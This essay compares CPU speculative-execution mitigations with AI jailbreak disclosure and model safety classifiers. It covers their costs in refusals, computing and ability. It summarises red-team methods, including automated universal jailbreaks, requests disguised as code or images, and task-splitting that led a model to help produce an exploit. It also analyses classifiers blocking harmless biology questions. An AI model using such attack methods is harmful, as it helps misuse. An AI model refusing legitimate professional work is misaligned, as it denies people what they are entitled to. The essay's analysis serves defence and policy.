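A severity score is useful only if somebody receives the report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, then submit their findings for grading against criteria they cannot see. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need its consent to discuss jailbreaks outside the program, even those that have been repaired.

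After the suspension, Anthropic opened a second program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. They may also warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programs to outside pressure, since the risk from biological weapons is no smaller than the risk from hacking.

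Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws. Google says it does this because repairing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a single answer but could not describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

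Secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, since anyone who reads about it can use it. Processor embargoes exist for the same reason, but they end. A permanent ban on discussion prevents outsiders from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. It may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company, even though one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies have reasons to play down the reports they receive. Acknowledging a failure hurts a company's reputation and could help people who later sue it.

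Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers, so both writers belong to the group that would benefit from better channels. But the terms they object to appear in the companies' own rules. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid, legitimate channels, some researchers may sell jailbreaks on a black market. By that reasoning, researchers who want money have little reason to choose its unpaid cybersecurity program.

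Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them by one public standard, notify every affected company and set a limited embargo. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. Developers can still choose not to respond to these reports.

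### Retraining on a few examples

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that repairs must be slow. They point to methods that let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. For instance, a developer could adapt the method Sharma and colleagues used to train the first Constitutional Classifiers, and have a language model write many variations of the reported trick. This helps only if the next attacker also uses a variation of a known trick. A classifier that has learned to recognize requests disguised as translation exercises, on thousands of subjects, can still miss a different kind of disguise.

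The repair of the Amazon technique is good evidence that such retraining can be quick and effective against a known method. Other methods may remain, and even after OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks. Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the institute presented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer who repairs jailbreaks one report at a time could fall behind an attacker using such a technique, unless monitoring detects the attacker's search early.

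### Faster repairs, but no list of what remains

The known processor repairs took months. About eight months passed between the ETH Zurich group's work on Branch Privilege Injection and the public repair, and six between the first report of Interrupt Injection and its publication. After that, a microcode update has to reach each machine through its manufacturer, and a new kernel protects only the people who install it. Anthropic deployed a retrained classifier less than three weeks after the Amazon report, and it protected every user of the hosted model at once. This is only one case, and Anthropic had an unusually strong incentive to hurry while its best model was unavailable.

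The speed comes more from hosting than from anything particular to AI. Cloudflare, which runs many customers' programs side by side on its own servers, had a similar advantage. In 2026, researchers using only accounts they controlled showed that its isolation of those programs was not enough to stop a speculative-execution attack. The Hacker News reports that Cloudflare repaired its production systems centrally by improving the isolation and adding hardware memory protection. It did not have to wait for new chips or for its customers to update anything. The developer of an open-weight model, however, is in a worse position than a chip maker, because people can keep running the old copy forever.

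Central control also makes it easier to deploy a bad repair. A retrained classifier can start blocking requests that worked the day before, and its developer can check only a sample of the effects. By contrast, clearing the branch predictor at a particular boundary may slow a program down but doesn't change its results.

Processor researchers cannot list every remaining variant either, and new ones have kept appearing for eight years. But they can search systematically, because a chip has a limited number of predictors, buffers and protection boundaries. The ETH Zurich group found VMScape this way, by checking which boundaries predictions could cross. Existing repairs also often cover new findings. In April, AMD (2026) concluded that one reported technique could help exploit existing flaws such as variant 1, and that its existing guidance still applied. In August, AMD's *Efficient Symbolic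 Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) reached the same conclusion about a tool that finds vulnerable code more effectively. A manufacturer has an interest in calling a finding old, but others can test the claim because the guidance specifies which measures to apply and where.

There is no comparable inventory of ways to phrase a request. At best, developers could estimate how many jailbreaks remain from how often independent searchers find the same ones. If one team finds A jailbreaks, another finds B, and C are common to both, a standard estimate of the total is

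total ≈ (A × B) / C

If one team finds 20 jailbreaks, another finds 30, and 6 are in both sets, multiplying 20 by 30 and dividing by 6 gives an estimated total of 100, of which the two teams together have found 44. The true number would probably be higher, because the formula assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. Testers would also have to agree on when two prompts count as the same jailbreak, and somebody would have to compare the teams' reports, which non-disclosure agreements with separate companies now make difficult.

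## What processor mitigations cost in speed

The slowdown from mitigations depends mainly on the program and the age of the processor. Programs that mostly calculate lose almost no speed on any chip. Programs that constantly call on the operating system took over 30% longer on older Intel processors, but less than 3% longer on the newest Intel designs of 2021. JavaScript benchmarks in a browser scored 15% to 25% lower on both old and new chips.

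These figures come from *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022), which is also a chapter of Behrens's thesis. Earlier benchmarks had shown that mitigations slowed computers down. The three researchers wanted to know which mitigations caused the slowdown, and why the effect of some had shrunk while that of others had not.

### One mitigation at a time

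The researchers tested five Intel and three AMD processors, ranging from a two-core laptop chip to a 32-core server chip. The machines differed in so many ways that the researchers mainly compared each one with itself. They started Linux with its default mitigations, then switched these off one after another through the boot settings. They did the same with Firefox's defences through the browser's configuration page. They took the speed gained at each step as the slowdown that mitigation had caused.

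Scores for a single set-up varied by a couple of percent from run to run, as much as some of the effects the researchers were looking for, so they repeated each test until the margin of error on the average was small.

| Workload | What it exercises | Cost of the default mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEBench | Short requests to the kernel | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
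| Octane 2 in Firefox | JavaScript | 15% to 25% across generations |
| LEBench in a virtual machine | A customer's program on a rented machine | Within 3% either way |
| File tests on an emulated disk | Switches between a virtual machine and its host | Median under 2% |
| Three PARSEC programs | Heavy calculation in one process | Usually within 0.5%, never over 2% |

Two mitigations caused most of the performance loss on LEBench. Page-table isolation, which defends against Meltdown, reduced performance by about 10% on its own. The other mitigation clears the processor's internal buffers to defend against microarchitectural data sampling. AMD's chips never needed either one, so they lost much less performance from the start. Intel's newest designs don't need them either, and their small remaining loss comes from mitigating Spectre variant 2.

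The LEBench figure is an average over many operations, some of which slowed down far more. On Broadwell, Intel's 2014 design, a wide range of kernel operations took 25% to 100% longer. Those that did the least work slowed by the largest percentage, because the mitigations add about the same delay to every request, short or long.

### The cost of crossing a boundary

A simple formula explains most of the table:

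overhead = cycles per boundary crossing × crossings per second ÷ clock rate

Overhead here is the extra running time as a percentage of the program's running time without mitigations, and crossings are counted per second of that unmitigated time. Suppose a mitigation adds 500 cycles to each crossing on a 3 GHz processor. A program that crosses a million times a second would take about 17% longer, while one that crosses 30,000 times a second would take 0.5% longer, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in most benchmarks.

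The tests fit this pattern. LEBench made millions of kernel calls per second. The emulated disk caused only tens of thousands of switches between the virtual machine and its host, so the slowdown was small even though each switch probably took longer than a kernel call. The PARSEC programs made almost no kernel calls.

Behrens also timed the individual steps. The table compares Broadwell with Intel's 2021 server design.

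| Step | Broadwell | Ice Lake Server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching page tables, on entering the kernel and again on leaving | 206 cycles each time | Not needed |
| Clearing internal buffers before leaving the kernel | 610 cycles | Not needed |
| Discarding jump predictions when changing processes | 5,573 cycles | 836 cycles |
| Refilling the return predictor when changing processes | 130 cycles | 69 cycles |

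On Broadwell, two page-table switches and one buffer clearing add 1,022 cycles to every kernel call, while the instructions that enter and leave the kernel take 89 cycles in total. At the test machine's 2.4 GHz, a program making 100,000 calls a second would take about 4% longer, and one making a million would take about 43% longer.

Most mitigations did not become much faster from one processor generation to the next. The main exception is discarding jump predictions, which did become much faster, but this happens only when the processor switches processes, which takes several thousand cycles anyway. Kernel calls sped up because new chips no longer needed the slowest mitigations.

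Hardware defences also slow the processor, though by less. On newer Intel chips that separate the kernel's jump predictions from those of ordinary programs, entering the kernel usually took about 70 cycles. Once in every 8 to 20 entries it took another 210, an average of roughly 10 to 26 extra cycles per entry. Behrens could not fully explain the pattern, but in some tests the chip seemed to clear its predictions during the slow entries.

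A few mitigations do not slow programs down. Older versions of Linux left one program's floating-point numbers in the processor until another program needed the space, and an attacker could read them. Linux now saves and restores these numbers whenever it switches between processes. Modern chips have fast instructions for this, so some programs run faster than before.

### Rearranging the kernel for older chips

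Owners of older machines can't wait for hardware fixes, so Behrens and his colleagues tried to reduce the number of crossings that need protection. Their experimental operating system, Ward, gives each process its own view of the kernel, containing only data the process may safely learn. Many kernel calls can run entirely within that view, and because it holds nothing secret to leak, the processor doesn't have to switch page tables or clear its buffers. When a call needs other data, such as a shared file, Ward switches to the full kernel and applies the usual mitigations.

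On Broadwell, 18 of 30 LEBench operations ran in Ward at within 5% of their unprotected speed. With standard mitigations, the median loss was 19%. A common command in the Git version-control system took 11.2% longer in Ward, compared with 24.6% longer under standard mitigations. Switching between processes still needed the full set of mitigations and remained several times slower than without them. Ward also uses more memory, and its developers built it on a research kernel much simpler than Linux. Applying Ward's approach to Linux would mean sorting a vast amount of kernel data by what each process may see.

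### Why JavaScript did not recover

When a script shares a process with the browser engine that runs it, the processor doesn't switch page tables between them, so a mitigation can't be applied at that switch. Instead, the engine protects each risky operation separately. The formula still works if every array access counts as a crossing. In a made-up case, a one-cycle delay on each of 120 million accesses per second would take up 4% of the cycles on a 3 GHz processor.

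Index masking slowed Firefox by about 4% on Octane 2. The masking instruction itself is quick, but it makes the read wait for the array's length, so the processor can't save time by speculating. Protecting checks of object types slowed Firefox by roughly another 6%. JavaScript variables can hold any kind of value, and a processor that guesses the wrong type may read memory outside the object, so Firefox blanks out the object's address whenever the type check fails.

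Together, the defences against variant 1 accounted for about half of the browser's slowdown. They had no measurable effect on LEBench, which tests the kernel, where programmers had protected only selected places. Because variant 1 remained in new chips, a browser on a 2021 processor needed the same extra instructions as one on a 2014 processor.

Behrens suggests that chip makers could at least make masking faster. A processor could recognize a masking instruction followed by a read and handle the pair specially. Browser engines generate machine code as they run, so an update could let them use such a feature within weeks, without changes to any website.

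### Protections that defenders left off

Much of the other half of the browser's slowdown came from protection against variant 4, or speculative store bypass. The only defence Behrens lists is a processor mode that stops a read from running ahead of earlier, unfinished writes. When he forced this mode on, the PARSEC programs, which the default mitigations barely slow, ran up to 34% slower. The slowdown was generally larger on newer chips.

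Linux's developers left the mode off unless a program asked for it, because they judged that the attack was too difficult and that the protection slowed programs too much to impose on everyone. But Linux also turned the mode on for any program that used seccomp, a feature that limits what a program may ask of the kernel, and Firefox used seccomp. Linux stopped doing this in version 5.16, released in January 2022, but the researchers had tested earlier versions. Firefox on a newer kernel should therefore lose less speed than the 15% to 25% they measured, even though the chips still have the flaw.

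Behrens thought the change might mean the protection had never been necessary, but that is only one reading, since the V8 team did get a variant 4 attack to work after much refinement. Linux still uses the same arrangement. Kaplan (2025), an AMD engineer who works on Linux's mitigations, noted in August that programs still have to opt in to the default protection.

Linux also declined to turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core and its buffers. Turning it off would slow a machine considerably, because the machine could run fewer programs at a time. Behrens reports that the developers accepted the risk of leaks between the two programs. An attacker using microarchitectural data sampling cannot choose which address to read, which makes the attack harder to use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel mobile CPUs have achieved up to 95x performance uplift* lists Intel's Lunar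 Lake and Panther Lake laptop chips as running one thread per core, so they have no multithreading to turn off.

Cloud companies face a harder choice because their customers are strangers to one another. According to the abstract of *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, complete protection would require clearing several buffers very frequently and halting the neighbouring cores, which would cause an unacceptable loss of speed in realistic use. The talk proposed address space isolation, which, like Ward, keeps secrets out of reach for as much of the kernel's work as possible.

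In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed to drop Spectre mitigations from the software that runs general computations on Intel graphics chips. They expected programs to run up to 20% faster. They considered the mitigations redundant because the kernel already had Spectre defences, which was not the reasoning behind Linux's decision on variant 4. Someone running a modified kernel without those defences would lose protection.

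### Choosing mitigations by who shares the machine

Administrators can also turn off mitigations that Linux turns on, but until recently this required expertise. Kaplan (2024), in *Attack vector controls for speculation mitigations*, counted more than a dozen settings for speculation flaws and said that it took a security expert to know which were safe to turn off.

Linux gained a simpler set of controls in 2025. Instead of asking about individual flaws, they ask who might attack whom. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* distinguishes five routes:

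- **User to kernel:** a program reads the kernel's data.
- **User to user:** one program reads another's data.
- **Guest to host:** a virtual machine reads data from the software that manages it.
- **Guest to guest:** one virtual machine reads another's data.
- **Cross-thread:** a program or virtual machine reads data from whatever is sharing its core.

The first two protections are on by default, as are the two for virtual machines if the kernel can host virtual machines. By default, Linux applies only the cross-thread mitigations that leave multithreading running, and an administrator has to enable the rest.

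A company that runs only its own virtual machines can turn off the guest-to-host mitigations with one setting. When researchers find a new flaw, the kernel's developers add it to the attack routes it affects, so the existing setting applies to it too. The routes are not fully independent, because the kernel maps all of the machine's memory and a program that can read kernel memory can also read other programs' data. Protecting users from each other therefore requires the user-to-kernel mitigations as well as the user-to-user ones.

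Kaplan (2025), in *Documentation/x86*, gives a reason for keeping the user-to-kernel and user-to-user controls separate. Kernel developers decide what code runs in the kernel, so new defences there can lower the risk over time. They don't control the programs people run, so the risk between those programs is unlikely to change.

The documentation suggests that owners of single-user machines consider turning off the user-to-kernel mitigations, and says the flaws have generally not been exploitable from inside a browser. That advice has needed more caution since September 2026. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Branch Target Reuse, a new form of variant 2 that targets the compilers that turn scripts into machine code, both in browsers and in the kernel. Opening a web page runs scripts written by strangers, even on a machine whose owner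 never installs strangers' programs.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Published slowdowns range from none to several-fold, partly because testers choose different programs. *Looking At The Linux Performance Two Years After Spectre / Meltdown Mitigations*, from the Linux benchmarking site Phoronix, averages only tests that mitigations are known to affect, so its figures overstate the loss on a typical mix of work. Older Intel desktop chips ran at 84% to 88% of their unprotected speed and older server chips at 77% to 79%. Two newer chips with hardware fixes reached 97% and 95%, an improvement that agrees with Behrens's results.

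The size of a reported loss also depends on whether testers measure speed or time. A chip running at 77% of its former speed has lost 23% of its speed, but each job takes about 30% longer, because 1 ÷ 0.77 is about 1.3.

Bowen and Lupo (2020), in *The Performance Cost of Software-based Security Mitigations*, found performance differences of up to 200%. They ran a broad mix of programs, from databases to video encoding, in virtual machines on a desktop computer with a 2014 Intel processor. In some tests, the results differed by as much as a factor of a thousand. If they calculated percentages by dividing each difference by the average of the two values, a common method, the result can never exceed 200%, and a thousandfold difference comes out at 199.6%. Few mitigations could plausibly slow an ordinary program that much, and some results rest on as few as three measurements, so the extreme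 results may well come from unstable tests. They are a poor guide to how much speed users lost.

Even the same benchmark can give different results in different browsers. The V8 team measured a 10% loss on Octane from masking list positions, compared with about 4% in Firefox. The two engines generate different machine code, and the teams used different processors and versions of the benchmark.

Speed tests may also understate the loss from mitigations, because some protections can remain in the baseline. Testers usually compare Linux's defaults with Linux booted with mitigations off. Phoronix's *Intel CPU Security Mitigation Costs From Haswell Through Panther Lake* (2026) did this with laptop chips from more than a decade of Intel designs. In *What about non-reclaimable performance losses?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, intelfx (2025) asked how much lost speed such tests miss. A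 boot switch does not remove retpolines that a compiler has already put into a program, and it may not undo changes to the processor's microcode. The "unprotected" machine may therefore already be slower than it was in 2017.

For a few programs, the hidden part of the slowdown is very large. Another participant in the discussion had seen retpolines slow Gforth, an interpreter for the Forth language, to between a half and less than a ninth of its normal speed. Behrens measured only 13 to 50 extra cycles per retpoline, but an interpreter like Gforth performs an indirect jump every few instructions. The same participant estimated that the best speculating processors run Gforth about ten times as fast as the best that execute instructions strictly in order. In the worst case, retpolines alone would cancel nearly all of that advantage.

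### Costs that arrive after the sale

In 2022 Behrens was optimistic because the mitigations still slowing new chips all addressed flaws researchers had found in the first months. Chip makers had fixed the later flaws quickly, or software had mitigated them with little slowdown. He made his forecast conditional on that continuing.

It has continued only in part. The Linux documentation now lists 18 entries for processor flaws, several of them newer than his study. When Phoronix retested Meteor Lake, an Intel laptop design that went on sale in December 2023, the chip averaged 93% of its launch-day speed, while other Intel and AMD hardware had mostly gained speed from newer software over the same period. *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* (2026) suggests that mitigations for Branch History Injection, a form of variant 2, may be part of the cause, because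 they reached the chip after its launch.

A comparison across two years of software can't isolate one mitigation, however. In *Performance evolution of route lookup on Linux*, Bernat (2026) timed how quickly successive kernels, from version 4.14 to 7.3, decide where to send network traffic. Ordinary code changes, including one of Bernat's own, had also caused slowdowns. Some test runs had an AMD-specific speculation mitigation turned off, so a reader who missed the note on the chart could mistake the effect of that setting for a difference between kernels.

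## What model safeguards cost in refusals, computing and usefulness

A model safeguard can leave the user with a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, whereas a processor mitigation only slows a program down. Safeguards also use computing power, and safety training can make a model worse at unrelated work. Researchers measure these effects separately because a safeguard may do well on one and badly on another.

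| What users lose | How researchers measure it | What the figure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests | Share of ordinary traffic, or of a set of test prompts, that the safeguard blocks | How the blocks are spread among users |
| Computing and time | Extra computing as a percentage of what the model needs alone | How long the user waits |
| Ability | Benchmark scores before and after safety training | Skills the benchmarks don't test |
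| A profession's access | Gap between the full model and what members of the profession get instead | Work they never attempt |

### Overhead and refusals in two generations of classifiers

The prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. To make a usable version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the written list of allowed content and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They also set limits on false positives, such as at most 0.5% extra refusals on one collection of real multi-turn chats, and then chose new blocking thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

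On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons, and refusals rose more on chemistry questions. When the researchers extended the same methods to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

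Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computing cost in stages. The table uses their own build of the first-generation design as the baseline.

| System | Computing relative to baseline | Production queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two external stages | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe plus external classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

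Most of the final reduction in computing comes from the probe. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and the final system refused slightly more queries than the two designs before it.

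Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The announcement also describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. That comparison is less sound because the older figure counts conversations, which can contain several queries, while the newer one counts single queries. The drop is about a third when measured from the table's 0.073%.

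The 0.05% figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began on 1 December 2025. It counts every refusal, including any justified ones, so the false-positive rate may be lower.

Extra computing doesn't always make people wait longer, because both generations check an answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's second check does make people wait, but it runs only on suspicious GPT-5.6 answers.

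### A thousand harmless blocks for ten catches

Even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones:

harmful requests blocked = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

harmless requests blocked = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 99 of every 100 blocks are therefore mistakes. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

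share of blocks that are correct = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Halving the false-positive rate would spare 500 harmless requests per million, while raising detection from 99% to 99.9% would catch less than one extra harmful request per ten million. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a fiftieth of the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

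A thousand false positives in a million requests would hardly matter if spread evenly, because someone who sends 100 requests a week would be wrongly blocked only about once every ten weeks. But if biologists sent 10,000 of those requests and got all the false positives, the classifier would wrongly block a tenth of their requests. A biologist who sent 20 requests in a session would then have about an 88% chance of at least one block.

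### Tests with harmless requests that look harmful

Few requests in ordinary traffic are close to the line between harmless and harmful, so researchers also build test sets of such requests. Models refuse much more often on these sets than in normal use. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used harmless prompts from the OR-Bench-Hard set to test two small open-weight models that read both text and images. With no outside safeguard, one model refused 25.8% of the prompts and the other refused 59.8%.

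The researchers then added ready-made safety classifiers and attacked the models with harmful requests disguised in eleven ways, such as writing them as computer code or putting the words inside a picture. A classifier that reads only text blocked none of the requests hidden in pictures. When the researchers had the model transcribe each picture first, the classifiers blocked 67% to 90% of these requests.

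The number of false positives this added depended heavily on the classifier. Llama Guard 3 raised the share of attacks blocked by 70 percentage points and the share of harmless requests blocked by 9 points. With WildGuard, those increases were 84 and 69 points.

Even with the best classifier and the added transcription and decoding, an attacker who could choose among the eleven disguises succeeded on 68% to 70% of harmful requests. A further screening step reduced this to 43% to 69%, but most classifiers then refused 83% to 91% of the harmless prompts. No combination in the main experiment kept the attacker's success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result applies to the combinations they tried and does not set a limit on what such defences can achieve. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the percentages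 are a poor guide to everyday use.

Anthropic's newest models refuse very few harmless requests when their outside classifiers are switched off. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports results under this condition for harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without standing instructions and 0.34% with the instructions it has on Claude.ai. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. Fable 5 refused 0.59% of the harmless requests on Claude.ai, so the widespread blocking that its users reported must have come mainly from the classifiers.

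### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Safety training changes the model itself, so it can affect answers that have nothing to do with safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the loss for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

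*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it better at solving problems but less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but made its reasoning worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two sets of safety examples, in which the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. The survey also describes earlier work in which training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

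The size of the loss depends on the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work that achieved a better balance by using safety examples with shorter reasoning. It also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check. It is meant to avoid any loss of general ability. The 2025 survey concluded that the methods it covered had reduced the loss but still left a slight one.

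Some safeguards seem to avoid this loss. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data left models' general knowledge intact. Classifiers that run outside the model don't change it, and Anthropic considers Fable 5 effectively as good as the less restricted Mythos 5 in any session without a fallback. But safety training can lower the quality of every answer, much as adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Outsiders can't measure that loss for Fable 5 because they would need the model as it was before its safety training.

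### How often Fable 5 fell back

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Each session counts once, however many requests it contains. News coverage also cited a figure of 0.05% of queries, and Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* reports that the company said fallback affected only a tiny share of queries. The 0.05% figure matches the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Sonnet 4.5, months before Fable 5 was released.

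Both figures could be true of Fable 5 only if its sessions were long or the actual share of sessions with a fallback was far below 5%. If each query had a 0.05% chance of triggering a fallback, a session would need about 100 queries to reach a 5% chance, while a session of 10 queries would have a 0.5% chance. Fable 5's classifiers also covered much more than Sonnet 4.5's, including most requests about biology and chemistry. The session figure is the better guide to Fable 5 at launch because Anthropic published it for that model.

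Neither average describes people who work near the blocked subjects. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, who studies the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5 fell back on the first message of essentially every session on his account, including one that said only "hello!". This is one user's report and does not establish why the classifier reacted. Several organizations also could not fully evaluate the model, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, which reports a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

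*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exams. Each prompt asked for only a letter in reply. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch, answered all 120.

The safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

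The overall 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, since half of them were close to biology or chemistry. The high-school biology result is more informative, because if 15 random questions all failed, the true failure rate would probably be above 80%. However, the first 15 questions in a file are not a random sample. Zero blocks out of 15 in computer security is weaker evidence, because this could happen by chance even with a true rate of nearly 20%.

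Whether these blocks count as errors depends on the definition. The biology questions were harmless, but Anthropic has said it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, a classifier intended to block virology questions works correctly when it stops a legitimate one from a vaccine researcher. A company can therefore report fewer false positives while still blocking legitimate questions from a whole profession.

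Anthropic has since changed the classifiers several times:

- **1 July.** Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it had retrained after the Amazon report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. A spokesperson had warned in Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.
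- **7 August.** Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could expect far fewer when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork.
- **1 September.** Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5.

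After the August change, about 15 of every 100 biology requests that used to fall back still would. Some of those are dangerous, and many are professional requests that Anthropic still intends to block. The 85% figure is the drop in fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

### Whether protection fell when false positives did

If a developer reduces false positives only by narrowing a classifier's safety margin, the classifier will miss as many attacks as before or more. A better classifier can reduce both false positives and missed attacks.

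Cunningham and colleagues seem to have achieved this, since their final system refused less often than their build of the first-generation design, and red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per query.

There is much less evidence on the August biology update. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't include the rate of missed requests or any results from people trying to jailbreak the new version. The new classifier could recognize plainly worded harmful requests as well as the old one but be easier to fool, so protection may have stayed the same or fallen.

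Anthropic compared the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using an automated attacker. The attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model, was told when the safeguards had blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point and try again. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5, and its classifiers flagged every example in a separate set of harmful requests.

But some of the reduction in false positives came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for security flaws, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders than to attackers. It still blocks searches of compiled programs for flaws, because attackers often lack the source code.

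Outside testing suggests how someone could misuse the permitted requests. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours on tasks that required an exploit for a known flaw. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and four of those sessions produced a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results on their own. If so, the permitted requests added little, and blocking them would mainly have hurt defenders.

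### Why developers accept more false positives in biology and hacking

In the base-rate example, the classifier blocks about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. If each false positive wastes a dollar of someone's time, blocking is worthwhile when each correct block prevents more than $100 of harm on average. A filter for rude jokes would probably fail this test, but one that might prevent an epidemic would pass even with a far higher false-positive rate.

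Anthropic similarly justified its broad biology block by arguing that misuse in such a field could be catastrophic. The company also thinks Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere, since the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. This matters because blocking a request prevents little harm if a search engine would answer it equally well.

Until Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it widened them because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work.

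Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a problem in gene therapy. The model outperformed specialized protein models without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Vaccine research also overlaps with dangerous work, because making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

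The concern is that Mythos-class models make hacking much easier and cheaper, and criminals can earn money from it. Anthropic therefore expects persistent attempts to get around the safeguards.

The dollar calculation leaves out what a blocked request might have achieved. Anthropic sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, so a false positive that delays a drug project could cost far more than a dollar. Whether the broad block helped or hurt users also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Anthropic says waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the block helped users in most other fields and left biologists with roughly what they already had, though they lost a great deal relative to an unrestricted release.

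### People whose work resembles misuse

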